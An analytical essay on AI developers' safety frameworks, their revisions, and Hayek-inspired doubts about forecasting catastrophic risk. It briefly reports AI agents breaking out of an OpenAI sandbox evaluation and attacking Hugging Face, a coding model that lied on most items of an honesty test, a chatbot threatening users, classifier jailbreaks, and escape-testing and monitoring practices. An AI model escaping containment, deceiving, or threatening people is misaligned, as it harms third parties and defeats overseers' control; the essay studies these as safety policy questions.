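However, developers can imitate escape clauses as easily as safeguards. Anthropic's first policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as when a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 it widened the exception to cover cases where another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of its thresholds without equivalent safeguards. In February 2025 Google DeepMind described some of its own safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and warned that it might adopt them only if others did. OpenAI added a similar escape clause that April. Anthropic made the distinction between its own plans and its advice to the industry central to version 3.0 of its policy, a year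 after Google DeepMind had taken that approach. It is hard to say who copied whom, but all three ended up with a rule that is convenient for a developer under competitive pressure.

Karnofsky has changed his mind about what developers copy. He once expected them to compete over the text of their policies, and expected that text to improve their behaviour. He now expects some companies to do good work because they employ people who believe in it, and the others to then match the parts that outsiders can see. This seems more realistic. It also implies that a useful practice outsiders can't see, such as careful maintenance of a computer system, will spread more slowly than an impressive public report.

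### Feedback

Developers have much more trouble finding out whether a threshold was in the right place or a safeguard was worthwhile than a shopkeeper has finding out whether he ordered the right goods. The shopkeeper can see the wrong goods still on the shelf a month later.

For example, when Anthropic tested its models for biological weapons risk, they passed most of the tests it could run quickly. The company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that it was high either. Anthropic therefore supported a long trial in a real laboratory. The results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended, so the findings described an older model. More than nine months after Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 safeguards, Karnofsky thought the company still had no compelling evidence that they had been necessary.

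Sometimes the feedback is much better. In February 2026 Anthropic set itself a target date of 1 January 2027 for finding jailbreaks of its chemical and biological weapons classifiers at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), staff built an automated system, compared its results with bounties run between April and September, and judged in October that they had met the goal. Anthropic judged its own results, but it had said beforehand what would count as success and had an outside group to compare itself with. Most of the goals in its policy are much vaguer.

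The clearest feedback came from an accident at OpenAI. In July 2026 a large group of the company's AI agents broke out of a cybersecurity evaluation and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had been relying on sandboxes, closed computing environments meant to contain a model during testing. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published that November, concluded that the company should not rely on sandboxing alone for highly capable models. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, monitors every internal use in which a model has tools, and has teams of its strongest models try to escape.

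A company also has to follow a rule to learn from it. If it announces one rule and applies another, a good outcome is not evidence that the announced rule works. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher describes several cases where she thinks developers did this. She writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog that records when companies change or breach their safety policies.

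In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "High" for cybersecurity. Gallagher argues that OpenAI's framework required models with that rating to have safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. OpenAI admitted that its measures might not appear to meet the required standard. It said that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the requirement only for models that can also act independently over long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure. Gallagher cites two outside analysts who found the wording clear.

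That same month Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The new version scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google had promised new evaluations after any material increase in performance. A spokesperson first said that the old evaluations still applied because Deep Think ran on the older model, and later said that Google had done additional ones. A week afterwards Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gallagher reasonably infers, but doesn't prove, that the new Deep Think had been running on that model.

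The plainest case is xAI, which set a rule in August 2025 against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a particular honesty test. One week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on that test. The company said the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding.

Gallagher sees these as failures of self-regulation. They are also failures of the experiment, since nobody can learn how well xAI's limit works from a model that xAI exempted from it. But she could find the discrepancies only because the companies had published their rules.

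### Do customers reward safer developers?

Stringham's exchanges had a strong reason to improve their rules, because traders who disliked the rules could go elsewhere. There is little evidence that AI customers do the same.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes the most specific claim in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He writes that many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited chose it because of a responsible practice it was known for. He asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down which practice it was. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He compares the effect to Adam Smith's invisible hand because it is decentralised and people underestimate it.

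This could work as a selection mechanism. Engineers are better placed than most customers to judge a developer's practices, and the best engineers are scarce enough for their preferences to matter. But Amodei gives no figures and is describing the appeal of his own company. He says only that there is "sometimes" a similar dynamic among customers. He also accepts that commercial competition drives a race to the bottom, and that his method works best for the leading company, which speeds up the whole field by being ahead.

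Customers have less reason than engineers to reward this kind of safety. A bank can tell whether a model makes costly mistakes or leaks its clients' data, and may well pay more for one that doesn't, but it can't tell whether ASL-3 classifiers have stopped an attack. A biotechnology company notices the classifiers only when they occasionally block a request from its own scientists, so when it complains, it is usually asking for weaker safeguards.

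Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment in February 2026 is a rough test of whether customers chose the company because of that commitment. If many had, some should have left. Gallagher, writing after the change, cites reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue was approaching $20 billion, which doesn't suggest that many left. This is weak evidence, because a single revenue figure doesn't show who left, and customers who disliked the change may have had no safer developer to switch to.

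### The revision record

Anthropic has published a changelog with each recent version of its policy. The latest covers nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them from 2026. Anthropic's reasons for the changes include new evidence, impracticality and competition, but new evidence is less common than one would expect if safety frameworks worked as experiments.

Anthropic released Version 2.0 in October 2024 after reviewing the framework's first year. It admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late, and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model, such as having it reason step by step. It extended the interval between full assessments from three months to six because the shorter interval had led staff to test often rather than thoroughly. It also dropped a requirement to leave a sixfold margin between the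 models it tested and a dangerous one, since nobody could estimate the margin reliably. It made both changes mainly because the old rules were impractical. Anthropic also made the framework stricter in places, adding a threshold for models that greatly speed up AI research.

In version 2.1, which followed in March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could help moderately well-funded states with their weapons programmes. It also dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it had built models at the level below, saying the promise added needless complexity.

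In version 2.2, on 14 May 2025, Anthropic slightly narrowed the range of attackers its ASL-3 security had to stop. It had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state, and it now excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic said it had reconsidered the threat and concluded that the danger would be large only if many people got hold of an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a widely shared jailbreak than through theft by an employee. The argument is sensible, but Anthropic cited no new test or incident, and it switched on the ASL-3 safeguards the same month. Since Karnofsky considers the stricter standard unrealistic in the time available, the difficulty of meeting it probably mattered more than the changelog suggests.

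Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) was a complete rewrite that removed the best-known promise in the field. This was a general commitment to have adequate safeguards in place, which implied that Anthropic would pause if they weren't ready. The new policy also made protection of model weights against the most capable states a recommendation to the industry. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start from strong future safeguards and allow itself to lower them if rivals didn't match them, but it now starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

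In exchange, Anthropic made new commitments. It publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and some that only its staff use. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals and reports its progress on them. It kept the safeguards already in operation.

When it announced the new version, Anthropic cited new evidence and impracticability. It said that the thresholds had turned out to be much more ambiguous than expected and that the highest level of security for model weights is "currently not possible", quoting a RAND report. It also complained that governments had acted slowly. Anthropic raises competition in the policy's introduction, arguing that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

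The four later versions mostly fixed problems in earlier ones. Readers pointed out that the threshold for automated research could refer either to faster progress in AI or to more productive researchers, and in April Anthropic specified the first. In July it revised the threshold again to address the case where AI systems sped up progress while other causes slowed it down. It decided that steady overall progress would not count as meeting the threshold, which it admitted "has proven difficult to operationalize". The revisions also gave a trust that helps govern the company the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports, but narrowed the right to read completely unredacted reports from all staff with regular clearance to a group of at least 200 employees.

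OpenAI's record is shorter. It published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and a new version in April 2025 that reduced the number of risk levels from four to two. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company announced another rewrite in August 2026, after the July attack and with Astra close to the Critical threshold. On 28 September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a framework to codify its new practices. It wanted to require structured, evidence-based arguments about risk, like those used in the aviation and nuclear industries, before continuing certain large training runs. By November it required a safety review before a model could move from research to use by staff, and another before public release.

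New evidence was clearly the main cause at OpenAI in 2026, but it is less clear who inside the company will preserve what it learned. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July, but OpenAI says the team still exists, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026).

Google DeepMind published its framework in May 2024. In February 2025 it added recommended security levels for its thresholds and a warning about depending on the rest of the industry, which reflects a concern about competition. The September version dealt more fully with models that might resist human control. These changes look like responses to research and to a wider view of the risks, and no public accident prompted them.

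### Learning or retreat

In July 2024 Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that such policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". Gallagher quotes the prediction and thinks version 3.0 confirmed it. Hermle and Leicht argued that training the most advanced models costs billions of dollars, and that the investors and computing companies who provide the money will not accept safety rules that reduce their returns. Even a developer that begins with sincere concerns about safety must therefore act more and more like any other business to stay at the frontier.

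Many people reacted to version 3.0 as Hermle and Leicht would have expected. Some supporters, who had presented the early policies as a workable form of pause, felt misled. Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, were also rather negative at first. They worried that Anthropic was now more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, that others would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises, and that Anthropic would both set its own goals and judge its own progress.

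Karnofsky replies that critics mistook a first draft for a binding promise. Anthropic could always revise the policy, though he accepts that the company is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. He would have proposed a much less ambitious policy in 2023 if he had known how people would treat later changes. He wants critics to judge each change on its merits, without presuming that any loosening is bad. If every loosening counts as a betrayal, cautious companies will promise very little.

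He also argues that the old promise was doing harm. Once a model passed the higher thresholds, Anthropic would have had to slow down or stop. That would have hurt the company badly and done the public little good, because Anthropic could not have convinced outsiders that the danger was real. He felt enormous pressure to find that models lacked the relevant abilities. He doesn't think this led the company to make unreasonable judgments, but a promise is a poor way to gather information if a company suffers under it for reporting bad news. Hayek's followers should find this persuasive, since they have long said much the same about factory managers who reported to central planners.

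Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, also considers the charge that Anthropic can revise whenever it likes exaggerated. He began pushing for the new approach in February 2025 and needed a year to get it adopted. But this means that when Anthropic restated the old commitment in version 2.2 that May, he had already begun arguing for a different approach. Outsiders who relied on the commitment during that year had no way of knowing this.

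Williams and Freund became more positive after studying the policy more closely. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. If it wasn't going to, it had two options. It could keep the promise and use the escape clause when the time came, which would have tempted it to play down the risk, or it could drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the second option because it is more honest. They also value the Risk Reports, which no other leading developer had produced in a structured way. Their defence assumes that the promise was already weak. If the promise would have stopped a dangerous model, being open about removing it does little to make up for the loss.

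The revisions would be easier to call learning if Anthropic had tightened burdensome rules about as often as it loosened them. It did some of both in 2024 and early 2025. Since version 3.0, it has mostly added duties to report, publish and submit to review, while the most important promise it dropped could have stopped it from building or selling a model. These later changes look more like retreat, though Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and made the changes before any threshold had forced it to act.

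But the pattern can arise without dishonesty. A developer's figures include what a safety rule costs but not the attacks it prevented, so a developer that revises its rules on that evidence will tend to discard the expensive ones, including some that were worth the expense.

OpenAI's experience in 2026 supports this explanation. The attack on Hugging Face made the harm visible, and OpenAI then accepted stricter rules even though they were a considerable burden. Constantin estimates that the new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead, and OpenAI also paused some internal training and held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model. This is more restraint than Hermle and Leicht's argument would lead us to expect from a company in a race, although it took an attack on another company to prompt it.

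## Do safety frameworks rest on forecasts nobody can make?

Safety frameworks rest partly on forecasts nobody can make. Nobody can forecast when or how someone will use an AI model to cause a catastrophe. A developer can set a sensible threshold without that forecast, because it only has to judge that a certain ability would make a certain kind of harm more likely. But it then has to decide which test would reveal the ability and which safeguard would be enough. Those judgements are much more specific and rest on less evidence.

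A critic who used Hayek against the frameworks would object that a few people are making rules for many, and that those few have hardly any past attacks of the relevant kind to study. On this view, the rule-makers choose tests that resemble an attack in ways they know how to measure, then describe their guesses in engineering terms such as levels, thresholds and standards. Hayek called guesses that pass as science "the pretence of knowledge," and he used the phrase as the title of his Nobel lecture.

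### The pretence of knowledge

Hayek (1974), in *The Pretence of Knowledge*, blamed economists for the inflation of the time. Because total employment tends to rise and fall with total spending, they had advised governments to keep spending high to maintain full employment. Hayek admitted that this theory probably had better statistical support than any other explanation of unemployment, but he thought it was false. He believed people lost their jobs mainly because labour had gone into making things in proportions that buyers didn't want, usually after governments or monopolies had distorted prices and wages. Nobody could measure the distortion, because nobody knew what the undistorted prices would have been, so economists left it out and attributed unemployment to low total spending, which they could measure.

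Hayek traced the mistake to a clumsy imitation of physics. Physicists can usually measure the factors that matter in their theories, but economists are tempted to treat a factor as important because they can measure it. He said he preferred "true but imperfect knowledge" to "a pretence of exact knowledge that is likely to be false".

A developer could easily make the same mistake, though Hayek was writing about economics and applying his argument to AI is a reconstruction. A company can test a model on a thousand virology exam questions in an afternoon, but it can't easily find out whether an angry amateur would keep going after his third failed experiment, whether he would notice an error in the model's instructions, or how many such people there are. If the exam scores are the only numbers available when the company has to decide, it will probably give them too much weight.

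### Patterns and particulars

Hayek thought more data alone would not solve economists' problem of prediction, because an economy has what the mathematician Warren Weaver called organised complexity. The behaviour of such a system depends on how particular parts connect as well as on what the parts are like. An insurer can use averages over many drivers without knowing much about each one, but an economist predicting a price would need to know what every buyer and seller knows. Hayek approvingly cited sixteenth-century Spanish scholars who said that the mathematical price of a thing depended on so many circumstances that only God knew it.

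He also gave the example of a ball game between players of about equal skill. Someone who knew the state of each player's attention, heart, lungs and muscles at every moment could probably predict the result, but nobody can get those facts. A spectator who knows the rules of various games can still tell which one is being played and what sort of moves to expect. Hayek called this a pattern prediction because it covers the general character of what will happen but not the particulars.

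Ten years earlier, his essay *The Theory of Complex Phenomena* had used evolution as an example. A biologist who understands natural selection can't say which species will appear next, but her theory rules some things out. If horses began giving birth to foals with wings, she would have to abandon it.

This mattered to Hayek because of the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that a theory is scientific only if some observation could prove it wrong. Pattern predictions pass that test, but fewer observations could prove them wrong than could disprove a prediction of where Mars will be on a given day. *Hayek's The Theory of Complex Phenomena*, an introduction to a reprint of the essay, describes a hard choice between testability and insight, in which Hayek gave up some testability. It also mentions his remark that we would learn little from statistics about a collection of computers unless we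 knew the programs they were running. AI developers are in a similar position, because they have every number that makes up a model but still can't read most of them as a program.

Scheall, in *Lesser Degrees of Explanation*, finds a further difficulty in Hayek's method. Economists lack the facts to fill in their models, but the models may also leave out so much that even all the facts wouldn't yield a precise prediction. An AI developer has both problems, because it doesn't know who the attackers are and has no well-tested theory for using an AI model's score on a biology test to estimate how many people might die.

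A safety framework contains predictions of both patterns and particulars. One fairly safe pattern prediction is that more people will be able to attempt a biological weapon if expert help becomes easy to get. The framework also includes predictions of particulars, such as that a biology graduate using a specific model would get past the stage that used to stop him, and that specific classifiers will prevent this.

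Hayek also warned about coercion. He feared that people who believed they had such knowledge would give some authority new power over others, and that the authority would then interfere with the market. He worried less about overconfidence in the physical sciences, where a failed attempt may at least teach something. A developer can't fine or imprison anyone, so his warning about ignorance applies to a company's policy better than his warning about coercion does.

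### Who doubts forecasts about AI

Several writers have raised such doubts about AI, though none applies a Hayekian argument directly to company frameworks. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen comes fairly close. In his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of October 2023, he writes that Hayek's knowledge problem overwhelms any centralised economic system, because the real information is "on the edges", with the people closest to the buyer. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) quotes his list of ideas he considers enemies of progress, which includes existential risk, the precautionary principle, "trust and safety" and "risk management".

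Companies employ people to do trust and safety work, so Andreessen's hostility does extend to private policy. But he uses Hayek against planned economies and doesn't explain how the argument would apply to a company managing its own risks. He also argues that AI could prevent many common causes of death, from car crashes to pandemics. Axios thought this could have made a powerful case against slowing down, but it is also a more ambitious forecast than most safety teams make.

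The economist Tyler Cowen distrusts all long-range forecasts. In his March 2023 Marginal Revolution post *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, he argues that nearly all living Americans have spent their lives without truly radical technological change, and that AI is about to end that. He says nobody can foresee what it will do, just as nobody foresaw the effects of the printing press. In the version The Free Press republished as *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, he calls "radical agnosticism" the correct response to predictions of catastrophe, since all specific scenarios are pretty unlikely. He still supports practical work on making AI safer.

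Daily Nous (2023), a news site for philosophers, describes the people Cowen criticises as making broad judgements about whether developments in AI are good or bad. The staff who write a safety threshold judge something narrower, usually the next model or two, and Cowen accepts that people can predict the short term, "albeit imperfectly".

Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* that having no idea what will happen is no reason to think it will be fine. Cowen's remark about specific scenarios has a related weakness. If there were thirty independent ways for AI to cause a catastrophe, each with a 1% chance, the chance of at least one happening would be about 26%.

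Anthropic has expressed similar doubts about its own ability to predict. *0. Introduction*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the company as saying that even the near-future behaviour of AI systems is very hard to predict, and that judging the safety of later systems in advance seems even harder. Anthropic took this as a reason to spread its research over several approaches, in case its view of the risks was wrong.

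In AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that there is no sound basis for a figure such as a 10% chance of human extinction from AI. An insurer can work from past accidents among similar drivers, but AI has caused no past extinctions. Astronomers have never observed an asteroid strike big enough to end civilisation, but they know enough physics to extrapolate from the thousands of small strikes they have observed, and nobody has a comparable theory of AI.

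That leaves personal judgement, and people's judgements differ widely. In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, after participants had spent months trying to persuade one another, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median specialist forecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, and another quarter said 0.25% or less.

Narayanan and Kapoor explain why track records, which normally show which forecasters to trust, don't help with very rare events. Suppose two forecasters both know the true probability of everything, but one never gives a figure below 1%. When the true chance is one in a million, she overstates it by a factor of ten thousand. But if true probabilities are spread evenly, her habit affects only about one forecast in a hundred, and even then it worsens her score very little. A 95% chance of the better forecaster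 scoring better would require about a hundred million forecasts under a logarithmic scoring rule, and about a trillion under the Brier score, which averages the squared errors.

They limit their conclusion to governments. They argue that a state that restricts people's freedom should be able to give reasons that reasonable people would accept, and that a guess isn't good enough. They expressly allow that such forecasts may be useful to companies. They also think milestones, such as how well AI will do on a given test, are easier to forecast, and most thresholds in company frameworks describe abilities without giving any odds of extinction. Using their essay to argue against company frameworks therefore goes beyond what it claims. But their warning about the huge gap between test scores and real-world effects applies to companies with little adjustment.

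In *Law Proofing the Future*, the law professor Gregory Dickinson (2026) explicitly uses Hayek to criticize AI legislation. To write good rules for self-driving cars, he says, legislators would need to understand the sensors and software, how people in each community drive, how much risk each person will accept, and the local roads and weather. Some of this knowledge doesn't exist until somebody has to make a choice. For example, Dickinson did not know how much fire insurance he wanted until he bought a house.

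Dickinson adds that after a century of interest, researchers still disagree about whether moderate drinking is bad for us, so he sees little hope of wise laws about generative AI. Lawmakers can guess, but once they put the guess in a statute, people are punished for departing from it. "Error becomes law," he writes. He would mostly leave judges to apply old general principles, such as liability for harm, to new cases. A company's framework is also a guess, but the company can change it within months, as Anthropic often has, and nobody breaks the law by ignoring it. Dickinson's argument would apply much more directly if a legislature copied the framework into a statute.

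### Four judgements in one threshold

The row on existing chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's policy depends on the developer getting at least four judgements right, although Anthropic doesn't divide it up this way.

One judgement is about the route to harm. Anthropic supposes that people with a basic technical background could cause a catastrophe if a model supplied the know-how they lack. But perhaps most such people fail because they lose interest, quarrel or can't buy the equipment, in which case better advice would change little. Or the greater danger may come from a route nobody has listed.

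The company also has to decide which ability makes that route possible. In their comments on Google DeepMind's framework in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue that a model might help someone engineer a pathogen because it has a lot of practical knowledge of biology, because it can learn any skill quickly, or because it is good at long-term planning and delegation. Any one of these might be enough, so a developer that watches only for practical knowledge could miss a model that is dangerous because it plans well.

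The company then needs a test that detects the ability. A poor result doesn't prove that the ability is missing, because the testers may have failed to draw it out. Some models that seemed to lack certain abilities showed them when prompted to reason step by step. A good result can also mislead, because a model may answer exam questions about a pathogen but be little use to someone in a laboratory.

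Finally, the company has to judge that its safeguard is sufficient. The classifiers must stop determined attackers, including those who use tricks nobody at the company has thought of, for as long as the model is available.

Suppose that each of these judgements has an 80% chance of being right, and that they are independent, so that a mistake in one makes a mistake in another neither more nor less likely. The chance that all four are right is then

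0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41

or 41%. The developer has probably made a mistake somewhere, even though each step looks sound. This is easy to overlook, because someone who checks the steps one at a time may well agree with every one of them.

The 80% is invented, and the judgements aren't independent, since the same staff often make several of them with the same picture of the attacker in mind. The example therefore doesn't show that real thresholds are wrong 59% of the time. The chance of getting everything right would be 80% if the mistakes always occurred together, and 20% if no two ever did.

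A mistake also doesn't always leave people unprotected. A test can raise the alarm too early, which inconveniences users but doesn't help an attacker. If half the mistakes at each step were on the cautious side, the chance of no dangerous mistake would be 0.9 to the fourth power, or about 66%. Some mistakes hardly matter. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 the stronger safeguards because it couldn't rule out the dangerous ability, so the protection didn't depend on clear test results. A classifier that blocks detailed questions about dangerous pathogens will hinder even an attacker whose plan nobody foresaw, as long as the plan requires asking those questions.

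### Conditions without dates

A defender of the frameworks can reply that an if-then commitment depends on a condition, not a date. A town council might promise to close a bridge whenever the river reaches a painted mark, without knowing which year the flood will come or whether rain or melting snow will cause it. A developer's promise that leaves out the date is likewise closer to a pattern prediction, which Hayek thought people could sensibly make.

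This reply is good but incomplete. The council still has to paint the mark at the right height, trust the gauge and know that closing the bridge will keep people safe. It can learn all this from earlier floods, while a developer has few earlier cases to learn from. The if-then form helps most with the route to harm and the ability that makes it possible, which the company can describe in general terms. It helps much less with the test and the safeguard, which have to work on a particular model against particular people.

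Testing schedules also depend on forecasts about timing. In its December 2023 framework, OpenAI planned to repeat its evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled. Effective compute is the computing power used to train a model, adjusted for better methods. Collman and colleagues object that nobody knew whether a smaller increase could push a model past a threshold. Google DeepMind planned alerts that would go off if a model might reach a dangerous level before the next round of tests. To set such an alert, its staff need at least a short-range forecast of how quickly models will improve, which is the kind Cowen thinks people can make.

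A developer can move even closer to pattern prediction by committing itself to fewer details, as Anthropic did when it stopped naming its tests in advance. This shows some humility, but the company also gives up some testability, as Hayek did. Econlib's *Theory and Method in Economic Science* notes that Hayek still regarded pattern predictions as claims that evidence could refute. If no attack happens, Anthropic can credit its safeguards and a critic can say that nobody needed them, so the company needs to say what evidence would change its mind.

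### The forecast behind doing nothing

A company that releases a model without a safeguard also relies on a forecast that nobody will do much harm with the model. Suppose a safeguard would cost $50 million a year and might prevent an attack that would do $100 billion of damage. Leaving it out saves money on average only if the chance that it would prevent such an attack in a given year is below 1 in 2,000. If nobody can estimate such chances, the company can't know that this one is low enough.

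Narayanan and Kapoor distrust this kind of calculation, with some reason. If the imagined harm is large enough, a tiny and groundless probability will justify almost any restriction. They compare it to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a slight chance of eternal punishment makes it rational to believe in God. They would rather governments chose policies that do some good even if the risk from AI is negligible. A reader replied under their essay that the policies should also do good if the risk is high, and asked how, if forecasts are so unreliable, they could be confident that restricting AI development is likely to increase the danger. That claim is itself a forecast, so Narayanan and Kapoor can't avoid forecasting altogether either.

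*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that waiting for better evidence isn't neutral either, because the available evidence is a biased sample. Companies disclose what suits them. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot had threatened users in 2023. Some effects are also much easier to measure than others. A good record can mislead too, as it did with the space shuttle Challenger, which had flown nine times before the launch that destroyed it in 1986. As an earlier example of a call to wait for evidence, the paper quotes a doctor who told the US Congress in 1965 that it should not act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence".

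Their point about measurement is very close to Hayek's. He complained that economists who accepted only numerical evidence ignored causes they had good reason to believe in. Someone who dismisses every danger that lacks statistics makes the same mistake, so Hayek's lecture gives little support for waiting for statistics before acting.

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that a poor understanding of the risks can be a reason to postpone substantive rules. But they say it is a reason to introduce process rules, such as risk assessments and incident reports, because these produce the missing knowledge.

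Casper and colleagues are writing about governments, but the distinction is also useful for a company's own policy. Anthropic needs only a modest forecast to justify running an uplift trial or publishing a Risk Report, since both are ways of finding things out, but it needs a much better one to justify a classifier that turns away a vaccine researcher. They may underestimate the burden of process rules, though. They call the downside of registering large models with a government practically negligible, which is plausible, but assessments and reports take more work, often from people who could otherwise be fixing weaknesses.

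### The charge that developers are too confident

Collman and colleagues examined five frameworks, in versions dating from December 2023 to March 2025, and concluded that the developers treated any risk they hadn't addressed as small enough to leave out. This is nearly the opposite of what a follower of Hayek may suspect, which is that developers restrict too much on the basis of too little knowledge. Collman and colleagues wrote their critique for a series published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, but they speak only for themselves.

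Collman and colleagues compare AI development to walking into a minefield, where people should avoid the mines they can detect, get better at detecting them, and allow for mines they can't yet detect. They think most developers try to avoid the dangers they can detect, do less to improve detection, and hardly plan for the rest. In its policy of March 2025, for example, Anthropic left highly persuasive models out of its commitments because it did not yet understand the danger well enough. Collman and colleagues point out that this lack of understanding isn't evidence that the danger is small.

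Three of the questions they think developers should answer nearly match the judgements behind a threshold: how likely a developer is to overlook a dangerous ability, to fail to detect it, or to have no adequate safeguard. The 41% example therefore supports their case as much as the case for fewer restrictions. It suggests that a developer's reasoning may be mistaken, but doesn't show whether its rules are too strict or too lax.

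The disagreement is about how to respond to ignorance. Hayek expects people to correct many of one another's mistakes if planners leave them alone, so he treats ignorance as a reason not to interfere. Collman and colleagues treat it as a reason to stop, because they think a mistake could kill everyone and leave nobody to correct it. They assert this danger more than they argue for it, but a reader who expects much smaller disasters can still agree that developers shouldn't assume an unexamined risk is low.

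They also disagree with Narayanan and Kapoor about numerical risk estimates. They want each developer to publish the total risk it thinks it is creating and the amount it is willing to accept, even if the figures are guesses. They note that NASA often publishes its estimates of the risk of catastrophic failure. But NASA can draw on tested parts and past flights, and a developer has no comparable evidence for estimating the risk of an AI catastrophe. Unless the developer explained very clearly that its figure was a guess, many readers would mistake it for the kind of exact knowledge that Hayek warned against claiming.

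More practically, they also want developers to estimate how reliable their safeguards are and how often their tests give the wrong answer. A company can count how often outsiders get past its classifiers and how often users discover an ability that its tests missed. Those figures would help outsiders judge the test and the safeguard, the two parts of a threshold that depend most on particulars. The figures wouldn't give the chance of a catastrophe.

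## How have the frameworks' forecasts turned out?

So far, developers have forecast their models' capabilities more accurately than how people would use them. They have reported models that reached their thresholds for biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated research. But in the largest public trial of its kind, novices in a laboratory gained much less from AI than most forecasters had predicted. It is also still unclear whether Anthropic's safeguards against biological weapons were necessary when the company introduced them.

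A framework rarely contains forecasts that outsiders can simply mark right or wrong, but they can check whether an ability it describes has arrived, whether that ability made harm easier, and whether the safeguard worked.

### Why Anthropic switched on ASL-3

Anthropic's decision to activate the ASL-3 safeguards began with a forecast. When Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model was well short of the threshold for help with existing weapons but had improved on tests that stand in for parts of the work. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company expected later models to approach or cross the threshold soon. It decided to give its next top model the stronger safeguards even if it hadn't established that they were necessary, because it wanted to be ready in time and expected to need practice.

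Claude Opus 4 then did clearly better than the older model on some of these tests. Some outside specialists who tried to get dangerous help from it said it was different in kind from any model they had tested. Anthropic released it under ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, but said it was still working out whether the model needed them and might remove them if it didn't.

A company can lose its evidence that a risk is low long before it has evidence that the risk is high. If a model does badly on written questions about viruses, it probably can't guide an amateur through making one, so a low score is reassuring. A high score is less informative, because the amateur still has to do the work by hand. By early 2025, models were no longer getting low scores. According to a METR (2026) post by someone who later helped run a laboratory trial, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on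 troubleshooting questions in their own specialities.

Karnofsky calls the gap between these two states of evidence a grey zone. In February 2026 he thought Anthropic was still in it and expected it to stay there for a long time. He also admitted a mistake in the original idea of such policies. He had imagined a single line that a company would cross early enough to prevent serious risk, but late enough that crossing it would have a realistic chance of persuading governments to act. He now thinks the early proposals may have overestimated how much the world would learn about the danger from tests of a model's abilities.

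In May 2025, Anthropic said it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 needed stronger safeguards. That is a much weaker claim than forecasting that somebody would make a weapon with the model, which Anthropic never did. Similarly, a doctor may splint a patient's wrist because she can't rule out a fracture. If an X-ray later finds no break, she wasn't wrong to use the splint unless she had already seen a clear X-ray. To show that Anthropic was wrong, a critic would need evidence that it already knew enough in May 2025 to dismiss the danger, and not just later evidence that the model was harmless.

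A weak claim, such as that a danger is possible, is a good reason for a limited, reversible precaution but a poor reason for a drastic one. Anthropic's first classifiers were fairly limited and reversible, since they covered only biological weapons and the company could turn them off. Biosecurity experts had told the company that AI could contribute most to long projects that often fail and require repeated questions. Anthropic therefore concentrated on stopping jailbreaks that would work reliably, because an attacker would need one that lasted through the whole project. It did not design the classifiers to hide single facts, such as the chemical formula of the nerve agent sarin.

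### A trial with 153 novices

Researchers soon began testing something close to that picture. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, spent eight weeks on tasks that model building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers. They included Claude Opus 4, so the trial bears directly on the decision Anthropic had made a month earlier.

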